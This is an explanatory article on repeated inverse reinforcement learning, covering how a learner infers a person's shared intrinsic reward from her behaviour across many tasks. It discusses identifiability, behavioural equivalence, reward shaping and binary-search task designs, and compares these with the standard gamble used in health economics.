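# Repeated inverse reinforcement learning: inferring one shared reward from behavior in many tasks

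## The problem: one person, many tasks, one hidden reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what someone wants from how they act. What they want is represented as a reward, a number attached to each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this reward and searches for behavior that collects as much of it as possible. The inverse approach suits activities like driving, where a person can show good performance much more easily than she can write down how to trade off speed, distance and courtesy.

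Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, gave an early statement of inverse reinforcement learning. It assumed that the learner has an agent's behavior over time in a variety of circumstances, its sensory inputs and a model of its surroundings. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) pointed out that most later work inferred the reward from behavior in one fixed environment, which never determines the reward uniquely. Repeated inverse reinforcement learning again uses behavior from varied circumstances, with one person acting in many tasks and a learner trying to infer the single reward she brings to all of them.

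### Policies, values and occupancy

The standard model of such behavior is the Markov decision process, which consists of an environment and a reward function. The environment has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution μ over starting states, transition probabilities P (the dynamics) and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. The reward function Y, which is not part of the environment, assigns a number to each state. A policy π specifies an action for every state, and it is optimal if no other policy outperforms it.

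The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that gave the problem its name, count a reward on arrival in a state, so the starting state s₀ contributes nothing unless the person stays there or comes back. The value of a policy is then

V(π) = (1 − γ) · E[ Y(s₁) + γ·Y(s₂) + γ²·Y(s₃) + … ],

where E is the average over chance. The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to 1, so a value is a weighted average of the rewards met along the way.

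This sum runs step by step, but one can also collect its terms state by state. Let η(s) be the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s: (1 − γ) times the expected sum of γ^(t−1) over all steps t ≥ 1 at which the person is in s. The list of these shares, one per state, is the policy's state occupancy η. Its entries are never negative and add up to 1. Each visit to s contributes Y(s) times the weight of that step, and the weights for s add up to η(s). Hence

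V(π) = Σₛ Y(s)·η(s) = Y · η.

A policy's value is the dot product of the reward and the occupancy. For example, suppose someone in a corridor starts at A, steps to B, then to C, and stays at C. With γ = 0.8, the occupancy is 0 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.8 for C. If B has a reward of 1 and C a reward of 10, the value is 0.2 + 8 = 8.2.

An environment determines an occupancy vector for each policy, and the optimal policy is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with the reward. Two policies with the same occupancy vector have the same value under every reward.

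### Why one task leaves the reward open

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) called the central difficulty degeneracy, meaning that many different rewards make the observed policy optimal. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. To choose among the remaining rewards, Ng and Russell used a heuristic, preferring the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse policies. This selects a reward, but the data alone do not support it over the others.

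Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze. Each square of a grid is a state, and the agent can stay put or move in four directions, except where walls block it. From every starting square, it takes a shortest path to a square x and stays there. One explanation is that x carries a large reward and every other square carries none. But if the agent goes through another square, y, whenever a shortest path to x allows it, then y could also carry a smaller reward. Observing the agent longer in this maze cannot show which explanation is right, because both fit its action in every square.

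Moving the walls can give the learner more information. In a second maze, the same agent's route shows that y is rewarding in its own right. In a third, x is 11 steps away and y only 4, and the agent heads for y. Suppose that only x and y carry any reward and that the agent stays where it arrives. Reaching a square at step k and staying there is worth γ^(k−1) times its reward, so the choice of y implies γ³·Y(y) ≥ γ¹⁰·Y(x), or Y(y) ≥ γ⁷·Y(x). With γ = 0.8, the discount factor in Amin and Singh's simulations, y must be worth at least 21 percent of x. The original maze gives an upper bound because an agent standing on y leaves it for x, so Y(y) is at most γ^(k−1)·Y(x), where k is now the distance from y to x. The learner needs both mazes to bound Y(y) from above and below.

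In general, if a demonstrator's optimal policy has occupancy η⋆, then Y · η⋆ ≥ Y · η for every other occupancy η on the menu. Each inequality rules out the rewards on one side of a plane, and the rewards that satisfy all of them form the consistent set. A single environment only allows comparisons between occupancies on its own menu. If those occupancies hardly differ in some respect, the demonstrator's choice gives little information about the reward in that respect, however long the learner watches.

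*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) argues that even unlimited feedback from a teacher in one environment leaves the reward ambiguous if the trajectories possible there do not differ in every direction relevant to the reward. The learned reward may then fail in other environments. In the paper's example, one of two environments is strictly more informative. Every reward that fits all optimal demonstrations in that environment also fits those in the other, but not vice versa. Teaching in the more informative environment produces a reward that works in both. A single environment can therefore be enough for a given purpose, but only if someone chooses the right one.

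### The repeated problem

In 2016, Amin and Singh proposed letting the learner run a series of experiments, in which it presents an environment, observes an optimal policy, and then presents another environment. Their motivating examples were a psychologist who rebuilds a mouse's maze and a researcher who asks a driver to cross several kinds of terrain. Earlier active learning methods in the field asked questions within a single environment. Other researchers had used data from several environments to predict or copy behavior, but they took those environments as given. As far as Amin and Singh knew, no one had chosen environments to identify the reward.

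Amin, Jiang and Singh extended this work a year later. They split the reward into two parts, with a person's working day as the motivation. She gets coffee, drives to the office and talks to colleagues, and each activity has its own goal. To all of them she also brings concerns about her health, her finances, and moral and legal principles. A task is therefore a pair (E, R), an environment together with a task reward R, and in each task the demonstrator maximizes

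Y = θ⋆ + R.

Here θ⋆ ("theta-star") is the intrinsic reward, which is fixed across tasks. Each of its coordinates lies between −1 and 1, which bounds the learner's search. The learner knows R and the whole environment, but not θ⋆. All tasks share the same states, actions and discount factor, but the starting distribution, the dynamics and R may change between tasks. Setting R to zero everywhere recovers the 2016 version, in which only the environment varies.

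"Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning" uses the example of a self-driving car. The intrinsic reward θ⋆ represents good driving in general, such as courtesy toward pedestrians and other vehicles, while the task reward R might be for completing a parallel parking maneuver. A car can park successfully and still box in its neighbors. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose two policies spend equal time parked, but one spends 0.6 of its discounted time in a state where a neighbor cannot get out, and the other spends none. The two policies have equal value under R alone. If θ⋆ is −0.5 in that state and zero elsewhere, adding it makes the inconsiderate policy worth 0.3 less than the other. This requires "parked with the neighbor free" and "parked with the neighbor stuck" to be different states, because θ⋆ assigns rewards only to states.

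Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) adopt the same split in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* and argue that it is reasonable to treat R as known. Checking whether a household robot has taken out the garbage or mopped the floor is fairly simple, but it is much harder to write down everything else the robot should do along the way, such as handling delicate objects carefully, saving electricity and closing cupboard doors. The assumption is also convenient because it leaves θ⋆ as the only unknown in each inequality (θ⋆ + R) · (η⋆ − η) ≥ 0.

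The human in this model cannot state θ⋆ directly, but she can act optimally for θ⋆ + R and judge how well the learner acts. Much earlier work assumed that a demonstration reveals her complete policy, including what she would do in states she never reaches. Amin and colleagues require only the occupancy of her optimal policy, which gives no weight to those states.

### Two protocols

The remaining question is where the tasks come from. Amin and colleagues study two arrangements.

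| | The learner chooses the tasks | Tasks arrive from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the task | The learner picks both E and R | "Nature" picks both, and may be an adversary |
| What the learner does first | It poses the task | It proposes a policy |
| When the human demonstrates | In every task | Only after a mistake |
| What the human reveals | Her optimal behavior for θ⋆ + R | Whether the policy was good enough; after a mistake, also the occupancy of her optimal policy |
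| What the analysis counts | Demonstrations needed to estimate θ⋆ to a set accuracy | Mistakes over the whole sequence |

When the learner chooses the tasks, it does not have to perform in any of them, so a task with no practical use can still be an excellent test. But choosing tasks freely requires a great deal of control over the demonstrator's surroundings, and Amin and Singh considered it unrealistic to assume that a learner can alter an environment arbitrarily. Partial control is more plausible. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robotics laboratory that can easily change an object's mass, friction or starting position but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. The learner in that paper picks dynamics from a fixed, finite list and sets no task reward. How to pick well from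 such a list is still an active research question.

When tasks arrive from outside, the learner acts on the human's behalf from the start. It proposes a policy with occupancy η, and its loss in that round is the value it has given up:

loss = (θ⋆ + R) · (η⋆ − η).

If the loss exceeds a tolerance ε, the round counts as a mistake (a "surprise" to the human, in the paper's informal language) and she demonstrates. Otherwise she is satisfied and the learner gets no demonstration. Tasks handled well add nothing to the count, however many there are. The analysis lets an adversary choose the tasks because a limit on mistakes that holds for the worst possible sequence also holds for every other sequence.

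This arrangement requires the human to supervise every round, which looks like a heavy demand. Amin and colleagues reply that she only has to answer yes or no, without reporting the size of the loss, and that a shortfall she fails to notice arguably should not count as a mistake. The second point is weaker when the harm appears late or she cannot see it at all.

### Identifying the reward and acting well

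A learner in this problem can try either to identify θ⋆ or to act well in the next task. Identification is the harder goal, and achieving it is enough to act well. Suppose the learner's estimate is within δ of θ⋆ in every state. Occupancies add up to 1, so for any policy in any task the estimated value is within δ of the true value. A learner that plans with the estimate therefore loses at most 2δ, even in an environment it has never seen, because it undervalues the best policy by at most δ and overvalues the one it picks by at most δ.

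The reverse does not hold. If the same environment comes back every day with R at zero, the learner can copy the human after one demonstration and never make another mistake, yet it knows no more about θ⋆ than it could have learned from the single maze. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) builds a method on this fact. Its algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, though it may never recover that reward. This is possible because, by the occupancy identity, a policy that matches the expert's occupancy also matches her value, whatever her reward is.

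Matching works only while the environment and the task reward stay the same. A memorized route to x stops working once the walls move. Glazer and colleagues found a more surprising failure with a simulated robot arm. They trained an expert to reach past a wall while meeting a simple extra standard (in one version, moving a point on the arm at a target speed) and collected 60,000 trajectories from it. Their algorithm learned a reward for the extra standard and a policy at the same time, and the policy learned the desired behavior. But when they trained a new agent from scratch on the learned reward plus the known task reward, the new agent did not learn that behavior, even with the same task and the same target.

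Ambiguous evidence only partly explains that result. The method alternates between updating the reward and the policy, each against the other, and nothing guarantees that the final reward can train a new agent by itself. A different training procedure might have done better with the same trajectories. Still, the experiment shows that an agent's good behavior is poor evidence that the reward was learned correctly.

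The two protocols emphasize different goals. A learner that chooses its tasks can aim directly at identifying θ⋆, since it can keep choosing tasks that reveal what it does not yet know. A learner that is given its tasks may never see the one that would resolve a remaining uncertainty, so Amin and colleagues judge it by its mistakes. They still care about identification in this setting because the human can stop checking the learner's work once it has identified θ⋆.

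## When two rewards count as the same

Behavior cannot determine the exact values of θ⋆. If the reward in every state rose by 5, the person would receive 5 more at each step whatever she did. She would have no reason to act differently, so no demonstration in any task could reveal the change. A definition of identifying θ⋆ must therefore specify which rewards count as the same.

Amin and Singh call two rewards behaviorally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever its actions, dynamics and discount factor. Amin and colleagues extend the definition to include task rewards, calling θ and θ′ equivalent if θ + R and θ′ + R have the same optimal policies in every task (E, R). Both definitions compare complete sets of optimal policies because a person with several equally good policies may demonstrate any of them.

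Representational unidentifiability is ambiguity between behaviorally equivalent rewards, and no experiment can remove it. Experimental unidentifiability is ambiguity that remains only because the tasks seen so far do not distinguish the candidate rewards. Amin and Singh consider representational unidentifiability superficial. A learner that picks the "wrong" one of two equivalent rewards still plans an optimal policy in every task, just as counting money in cents instead of dollars doesn't change which option is worth the most.

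Experimental unidentifiability can lead a learner to make bad decisions in new tasks. In the maze example, a learner that wrongly concludes that only x is rewarding can plan the wrong route once the walls move. This mistake is a failure of learning, because better-chosen tasks could have prevented it.

### When only the environment varies

When R is zero in every task, as in the 2016 version of the problem, the rewards θ and αθ + c are behaviorally equivalent if α is positive and c is the same constant in every state. Occupancies add up to 1, so replacing θ with αθ + c changes the value of any policy from θ · η to α(θ · η) + c, which keeps all policies in the same order in every environment. Amin and Singh prove this as their Theorem 2, using matrix algebra.

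Their Theorem 3 adds that no other rewards are equivalent. They choose one representative for each group of equivalent rewards by subtracting the smallest entry from every entry and dividing by the range. The worst state has a reward of 0 and the best a reward of 1, so (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Constant rewards are instead represented by zero in every state. Two rewards are equivalent exactly when they have the same representative.

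The proof starts with two non-constant rewards that have different representatives, u and v. It is enough to find one environment in which their optimal policies differ. The proof uses environments with two actions, each with the same effect from every state, so the person is choosing between two destinations.

- If u and v have different worst states, there is (swapping the names if necessary) a state s that is worst under u but not under v. Let one action lead to s and the other to a state t that is worst under v. Under v, always going to s is the only optimal policy. Under u, t is at least as good as s, so always going to t is optimal too.
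- If they have different best states, the same construction works with best and worst exchanged.
- If they agree on the best and worst states, they must disagree about some state s in between, say u(s) < v(s). Choose a probability p between these two numbers. One action leads to s for certain, and the other leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst with probability 1 − p. The gamble is worth p under both rewards, so the person takes it under u and goes to s under v.

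Utility theory uses the same kind of gamble to measure how much someone wants an outcome. The gamble shows where s lies between the worst state and the best, but it cannot show how much the person cares about the difference between the two, because mild and intense preferences lead to the same choices when nothing else is at stake.

### When a known task reward is added

With a task reward, the shared reward can no longer be rescaled freely. Proposition 1 of Amin and colleagues shows that θ and θ′ are behaviorally equivalent exactly when θ − θ′ is the same constant c in every state.

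One direction again follows because the occupancies add up to 1. If θ = θ′ + c, every policy's value is c higher under θ + R than under θ′ + R, so the same policies are optimal.

For the other direction, suppose that θ − θ′ is not constant and that the task reward is R = −θ′. A demonstrator with intrinsic reward θ′ then has a total reward of zero in every state, so every policy is optimal for her. A demonstrator with intrinsic reward θ has a total reward of θ − θ′, which is higher in some state j than in some state i. In an environment where no action leaves j, and where one action in i stays there while another moves to j, staying in i is optimal for the θ′ demonstrator but not for the θ demonstrator, so the two rewards are not equivalent.

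This proves the proposition, but it would make a poor experiment because the θ′ demonstrator is indifferent and might also move to j. Setting the task reward to R = −(θ + θ′)/2, halfway between −θ and −θ′, avoids the problem. The θ demonstrator's total reward is then (θ − θ′)/2 and the θ′ demonstrator's is the negative of that, so the θ demonstrator strictly prefers j and the θ′ demonstrator strictly prefers i.

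The learner knows the size of R, so it can use R as a unit of measurement. In the parking example, a task with no task reward could show that the driver dislikes boxing in her neighbors. A task in which avoiding it means losing a known amount of R shows whether she dislikes it enough to accept that loss.

Randomness in the demonstrator's behavior can also fix the reward's scale. An entropy-regularized demonstrator chooses actions at random but favors better ones, and her temperature sets how strongly differences in value affect her choices. When the temperature is known, how often she chooses a worse action reveals how much worse it is. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that her complete policy determines the reward's scale even in a single environment, although other ambiguities remain.

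### An example with three states

One candidate reward for the states A, B and C is θ₁ = (0, 0.2, 0.4). Adding 0.1 to the reward of every state gives a second candidate, θ₂ = (0.1, 0.3, 0.5), and doubling θ₁ gives a third, θ₃ = (0, 0.4, 0.8). A fourth, θ₄ = (0, 0.3, 0.4), differs from θ₁ only in B.

In the first test, R is zero. From every state, one action leads to B, and the other leads to C with probability 0.6 and to A with probability 0.4. B is worth 0.2 under θ₁ and 0.3 under θ₄. The second action is worth 0.24 on average under both.

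The second test has a task reward of (0, −0.3, −0.6), which is halfway between −θ₁ and −θ₃. The person starts in C and can either stay there or move permanently to A. The total reward in A is 0 under both θ₁ and θ₃, but in C it is −0.2 under θ₁ and +0.2 under θ₃.

| Candidate | Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | First test, R zero | Second test, R known |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ = (0, 0.2, 0.4) | (0, 0.5, 1) | Gamble | Move to A |
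| θ₂ = (0.1, 0.3, 0.5) | (0, 0.5, 1) | Gamble | Move to A |
| θ₃ = (0, 0.4, 0.8) | (0, 0.5, 1) | Gamble | Stay in C |
| θ₄ = (0, 0.3, 0.4) | (0, 0.75, 1) | Go to B | Move to A |

The gamble separates θ₄ from the rest, but only a task with a task reward can separate θ₁ from θ₃, as the second test does. Following the proof, R would be −θ₃ = (0, −0.4, −0.8). Under this R, a θ₁ demonstrator must leave C, while a θ₃ demonstrator is indifferent between leaving and staying.

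No task of either kind distinguishes θ₁ from θ₂. Amin and colleagues remove this last ambiguity by convention, setting the reward of a chosen reference state to 0 in every candidate. With A as the reference state, θ₂ becomes θ₁.

### The reward of zero

The all-zero reward does not fit neatly into this scheme. It makes every policy optimal, so it stays in the consistent set after any number of demonstrations. Yet it is not behaviorally equivalent to a reward under which some policies are better than others. Someone who wants nothing may act in any way, including exactly like someone who wants coffee. Amin and Singh still group this case with representational unidentifiability because no experiment can remove it.

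No algorithm can be right about both people. Suppose one always returned a reward of zero for the indifferent person. She could produce the same demonstrations as the coffee drinker, so the algorithm would have to return zero for the coffee drinker as well.

Amin and Singh's definition of identification requires an algorithm's output to be behaviorally equivalent to the true reward, unless the true reward is constant, in which case any output is acceptable. This exception is harmless while the task reward R is zero, because an indifferent person loses nothing under any policy. But when R is nonzero, the learner may sacrifice some of it to satisfy a preference the person doesn't have.

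Another solution is to assume more about the demonstrator. Skalse and colleagues assume that she takes every optimal action with some positive probability, so the learner can treat any action she never takes as suboptimal. A demonstrator who is indifferent would then show it by taking every action. Skalse and colleagues concede that the assumption may be demanding, but they argue that getting it wrong has mild consequences for planning, since the learned reward still makes no suboptimal action optimal.

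When the task reward R is known, a demonstration can refute the hypothesis that θ⋆ = 0. A person with no intrinsic reward would maximize R alone, so she would leave C in the second test above. A person who stays in C must therefore have some intrinsic preference.

In each task, θ = −R is still the one candidate, up to a constant, that fits any behavior, because it makes the total reward zero. If R is always zero, this candidate is the same in every task, so no task can rule it out. If R changes by more than a constant, the next task has a different candidate of this kind, and the learner can use that task to test the old one.

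### What the reward may depend on

So far, the reward has depended only on the state. Many methods let it depend on the state and action, (s, a), or on the state, action and next state, (s, a, s′). These rewards can represent more, such as a penalty for braking hard, but they also allow more ambiguity.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the most stubborn form, potential-based shaping. Give every state an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and add

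F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each transition. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted sum of these additions is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Everything cancels except the starting term. If the task can end, Φ has to be zero in the final states. Every policy that starts in s₀ gains or loses the same amount, so the optimal policies stay the same. The calculation doesn't use the transition probabilities, so no choice of dynamics can reveal the addition.

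Other bonuses do change behavior. Klassen's slides on the 1999 paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving toward a goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The cyclist drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters. A shaping term would have added reward as the cyclist approached the goal and subtracted the same amount as it moved back.

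Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on feature selection, restates in detail. If an added term does not have the shaping form, then for some dynamics and some original reward, every policy that is optimal after the addition was suboptimal before it. In the repeated problem, adding a task reward of the same (s, a, s′) type to θ can produce any original reward. Two intrinsic rewards on (s, a, s′) are therefore behaviorally equivalent exactly when they differ by a shaping term.

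This result holds for a fixed discount factor, which Amin and colleagues assume. The shaping term F depends on γ, and only a constant potential gives a term that is valid for two different values of γ. If the discount factor could vary between tasks, as in Amin and Singh's definition, the learner could detect shaping by any non-constant potential.

Rewards on (s, a, s′) have a further ambiguity when behavior is observed in only one environment, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. Suppose an action leads to B or C with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for reaching B and 0 for reaching C average 0.5, and so do rewards of 100 and −99, so behavior in this environment can't distinguish them. If the probability of reaching B rises to 0.6, the averages become 0.6 and 20.4. Changing the dynamics can therefore distinguish rewards that differ by redistribution, but rewards that differ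 only by shaping remain indistinguishable under any dynamics.

When the reward depends only on (s, a), shaping has to use the average potential of the next state, so it adds γ·E[Φ(s′) | s, a] − Φ(s) to the reward. This average depends on the dynamics. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even unlimited data from an entropy-regularized demonstrator in one environment do not determine the addition. But a learned reward stays fixed when the dynamics change, and *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that an addition that amounts to shaping under the old dynamics generally does not under new ones.

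The table lists what remains ambiguous after a learner has seen every possible environment with a fixed γ. The middle column assumes that R can take any value and may depend on the same variables as θ.

| The reward depends on | Left open when R is known and varies | Left open when R is always zero |
|---|---|---|
| State, action and next state | Shaping terms, which include constants | Shaping terms and scale, at least |
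| State and action | A constant | A constant and scale, at least |
| State | A constant | A constant and scale |

The words "at least" cover cases in which an action carries a penalty so large that no later reward could make up for it. When the task reward R is zero, the person never takes that action in any environment, so the exact size of the penalty never affects her behavior. A nonzero task reward can lead her to take the action and so reveal the size of the penalty.

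A small example shows how the rows differ. From state A, the action "left" leads to B and "right" leads to C, and the person then stays there. Let γ = 0.8, and let the potential be 1 at B and 0 at A and C. The totals below are discounted sums without the factor (1 − γ).

With rewards on (s, a, s′), moving from A to B adds 0.8, and every later step in B adds −0.2. The discounted total of those later steps is −0.8, so the route to B gains nothing overall, and neither does the route to C. Both routes still gain zero if "left" and "right" swap destinations, because the 0.8 depends on the transition from A to B, not on the action that causes it.

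With rewards on (s, a), the learner has to attach the 0.8 to "left in A" and the −0.2 to every action in B. Before the swap, the totals are again zero. After the swap, "left" leads to C and gains 0.8, while "right" leads to B and loses 0.8, so the altered reward favors C by an extra 1.6. If the person's real preference for B is worth less than that, the altered reward makes C the better choice, and seeing her go to B refutes it.

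When rewards are assigned to states, this addition is impossible, because it would have to add 0.8 for arriving in B from A and −0.2 for staying in B. The potential must be the same in every state. For example, a potential of 1 everywhere adds −0.2 to every state's reward, and this constant changes no choice before or after the swap.

A learner can usually reach these limits without seeing every possible environment. Two can be enough if their dynamics differ in the right way, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for this.

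### Equivalence for the tasks that will occur

Requiring two rewards to agree in every task may seem excessive. The proofs use environments that can send a person from anywhere to any chosen state, and a task reward that exactly cancels someone's intrinsic reward. A household robot is unlikely to encounter either. If two rewards disagree only in tasks like these, using demonstrations to tell them apart would be wasteful.

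The definition can accommodate this objection if we choose a class of tasks and call two rewards equivalent when they have the same optimal policies in every task of that class. The 2016 and 2017 results already use different classes. With γ fixed, tasks in which R is zero are a subset of all tasks, and a smaller class has fewer tasks in which the optimal policies for two rewards can differ. This is why θ₁ and θ₃ are equivalent in 2016 but not in 2017. A still smaller class contains only tasks with R at zero in which the person picks one state and stays there for good. In this class only the ranking of the states matters, so θ₁ and θ₄ are equivalent too.

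Skalse and colleagues develop this idea under the name "ambiguity tolerance". They compare the ambiguity a data source leaves with the ambiguity a given use of the reward can tolerate. In the repeated problem, the learner can therefore stop once all rewards that fit the observed tasks have the same optimal policies in the remaining tasks.

Choosing the class requires knowing the future tasks in advance, and a task outside it can turn a harmless ambiguity into a mistake. For rewards on (s, a, s′), Skalse and colleagues prove that even a very small change in transition probabilities can be enough. If a state and action have different transition probabilities in two environments, a reward that fits the first environment perfectly can have any expected value for that state and action in the second. The example with rewards of 100 and −99 works this way. The result depends on the reward varying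 with the next state, so it does not apply to the state rewards of Amin and colleagues.

Imperfect planning is another reason for caution. Two rewards may share their optimal policies throughout a narrow class of tasks but rank the other policies differently. A planner that fails to find the optimum may return a policy that is nearly optimal under one reward and poor under the other. Skalse and colleagues suggest preserving the whole ranking of policies in such cases. State rewards that differ only by a constant preserve this ranking, because they order all policies the same way in every task.

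## Identifying the reward when the learner may choose any task

If two rewards are not behaviorally equivalent, they lead to different behavior in some task. There are infinitely many candidate rewards, so the learner cannot test them two at a time. Instead, a learner that may choose any task can design each one so that the demonstration halves the range of possible rewards in every state at once. Amin and Singh did this in 2016 by changing only the dynamics. In 2017, Amin and colleagues gave a simpler algorithm that changes only the task reward.

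### Searching with task rewards

In the 2017 algorithm, the learner builds one environment and uses it in every task. It picks a reference state, s_ref, whose intrinsic reward is 0 by convention and which the person can never leave. In every other state, called a test state, one action keeps her where she is and the other takes her to s_ref. She starts in a test state chosen uniformly at random. Only the task reward R changes between tasks, and R(s_ref) is always 0.

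A person who starts in test state s can stay there for good or move to s_ref. Staying gives her θ⋆(s) + R(s) at every step, so it is worth θ⋆(s) + R(s), while moving is worth 0. If she acts optimally, she stays when θ⋆(s) + R(s) is positive, moves when it is negative, and may do either when it is zero.

Her state occupancy shows which action she took. The starting step does not count, so if she moves at once, her occupancy of s is 0. If she stays, it equals the probability of starting there, 1/(|S| − 1), where |S| is the number of states. The learner gets one inequality for each test state:

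- If the occupancy of s is 0, then θ⋆(s) ≤ −R(s).
- If the occupancy of s is above 0, then θ⋆(s) ≥ −R(s).

Both inequalities are true when she is indifferent, so a tie cannot mislead the learner.

The learner can therefore set the threshold −R(s) anywhere. Initially, θ⋆(s) could be anywhere between −1 and 1. If the learner always sets the threshold at the midpoint of the remaining interval, each demonstration halves the interval. After k demonstrations, the interval has width 2/2^k, and its midpoint is within 1/2^k of θ⋆(s). An error of at most ε therefore takes log₂(1/ε) demonstrations, rounded up, which is 7 for an error of 0.01 and 10 for an error of 0.001. Amin and colleagues give this bound in Theorem 1 as O(log(1/ε)), meaning at most a constant multiple of log(1/ε).

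For example, let A be the reference state and B and C the test states, with θ⋆ = 0.3 in B and −0.6 in C.

| Task reward in B and C | Total reward in B and C | Demonstration | Interval for B | Interval for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.3 and −0.6 | Stays in B, leaves C | [0, 1] | [−1, 0] |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.2 and −0.1 | Leaves B, leaves C | [0, 0.5] | [−1, −0.5] |
| −0.25 and 0.75 | 0.05 and 0.15 | Stays in B, stays in C | [0.25, 0.5] | [−0.75, −0.5] |

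The midpoints are 0.375 and −0.625, with errors of 0.075 and 0.025. Three demonstrations guarantee an error of at most 1/8, so by the earlier rule that the loss is at most twice the error, a learner that planned with these midpoints would lose at most 0.25 in any task. Each further demonstration halves that limit.

The same search works for a person with no intrinsic preferences. She is indifferent in the first task, so she may do anything. In the later tasks she follows R, so the interval for every state closes in on 0.

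### Searching with the dynamics alone

Without a task reward, the learner has no known quantity to measure the person's preferences against. Amin and Singh's algorithm therefore first finds her best and worst states, then uses them as the two ends of a scale.

To compare two states s and s′, the learner gives the person two actions in each. One keeps her where she is, and the other takes her to the other state. If she stays in s, then s is at least as good as s′, and if she leaves, s′ is at least as good as s. No action leads out of a pair, so one environment can compare up to d/2 pairs, where d is the number of states. The next environment pairs up the states she chose. Each round halves the number of candidates, so the learner finds the best state after about log₂ d rounds. Repeating the procedure with the states she rejected finds the worst state. With eight states, each search takes three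 rounds, and the two searches can share the first.

The learner then makes the best and worst states impossible for the person to leave. In each remaining state s, she has two actions. One keeps her in s, and the other is the gamble from the proof of Theorem 3, which leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst otherwise. The gamble is worth p on a scale from 0 to 1, so s is worth at most p if she takes it and at least p if she stays. The learner sets a separate p for each state and runs the binary searches for all states at the same time, starting each at p = 0.5.

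If the true reward is not constant, the inferred reward is within ε of it in every state once both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 (Amin and Singh, Theorem 4). The two searches for the extremes take about 2·log₂ d environments and the gambles take about log₂(1/ε) more, for a total of O(log(d/ε)).

The person from the table has rewards of 0 in A, 0.3 in B and −0.6 in C. Three contests establish that B is her best state and C her worst. On a scale where C is 0 and B is 1, A is worth 0.6/0.9, or 2/3. She refuses a gamble with p = 0.5, takes one with p = 0.75 and refuses one with p = 0.625, which places A between 0.625 and 0.75. Someone with rewards of 0, 0.03 and −0.06 would make the same choices in all six environments. Only the 2017 algorithm can tell these two people apart, because R gives it a unit of measurement.

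### The standard gamble

The gamble between best and worst is much older than inverse reinforcement learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces it to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to the later work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Its example is a traveler who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The numbers at the two ends of the scale are arbitrary, as they are in the repeated problem when R is always zero.

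Health economists call this method the "standard gamble" and use it to measure how bad an illness is. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* (Robinson, Breckons and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 302 members of the British public. In the conventional version, a participant compared ten years in a described state of health with a gamble between ten years of perfect health and a painless death within a week. The value of the described state was the chance of perfect health at which the participant found the two options equally good. The average value was 0.504 for a life with one seizure a year during which the patient stays aware.

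The survey showed each participant a list of eleven gambles whose chances differed in steps of 10 percentage points. Four questions chosen by binary search would have located her indifference point within an interval of 6.25 percentage points. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, the gamble was between a patient's own most and least preferred outcomes, as in Amin and Singh's algorithm. The interviewer started with a 100 percent chance of the best outcome and lowered it until the patient preferred a guaranteed intermediate outcome. This procedure is easy to follow but can take many more questions than binary search.

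Earlier work on eliciting preferences in Markov decision processes often allowed the learner to ask directly about bounds, such as whether the reward for some action is at least b. Amin and Singh's 2017 algorithm instead determines whether θ⋆(s) is at least −R(s) by watching whether the person stays. She never has to put a number on her preferences, or even know that anyone is measuring them, but she does have to experience the outcome. A survey can ask about death as a hypothetical, whereas a learner that uses Amin and Singh's gambles must be able to put the person in her worst state and keep her there.

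Robinson and colleagues had a related difficulty with short-lived conditions. Weighing one day of seizures against immediate death is so unrealistic that the answers would probably be biased. They therefore used a "chained" gamble, in which a milder bad state, the anchor, replaced death. If the anchor is worth h and the participant is indifferent between the condition and a gamble with probability p of perfect health and 1 − p of the anchor, the condition is worth p + (1 − p)·h. A learner could use the same method to keep the worst state out of most of its environments, but it would still need that state to value the anchor.

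### Why the number of states drops out

The number of demonstrations in Theorem 1 does not depend on the number of states. Learning about a thousand states takes no more demonstrations than learning about three, which seems too good to be true. The explanation is that a demonstration contains more information when there are more states. The person may start in any test state, so her occupancy shows what she would do from each of them. One demonstration answers a yes-or-no question about every test state, and the learner uses

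(|S| − 1) · log₂(1/ε)

answers in total. With 101 states and an error of at most 0.01, it needs 7 demonstrations but 700 answers.

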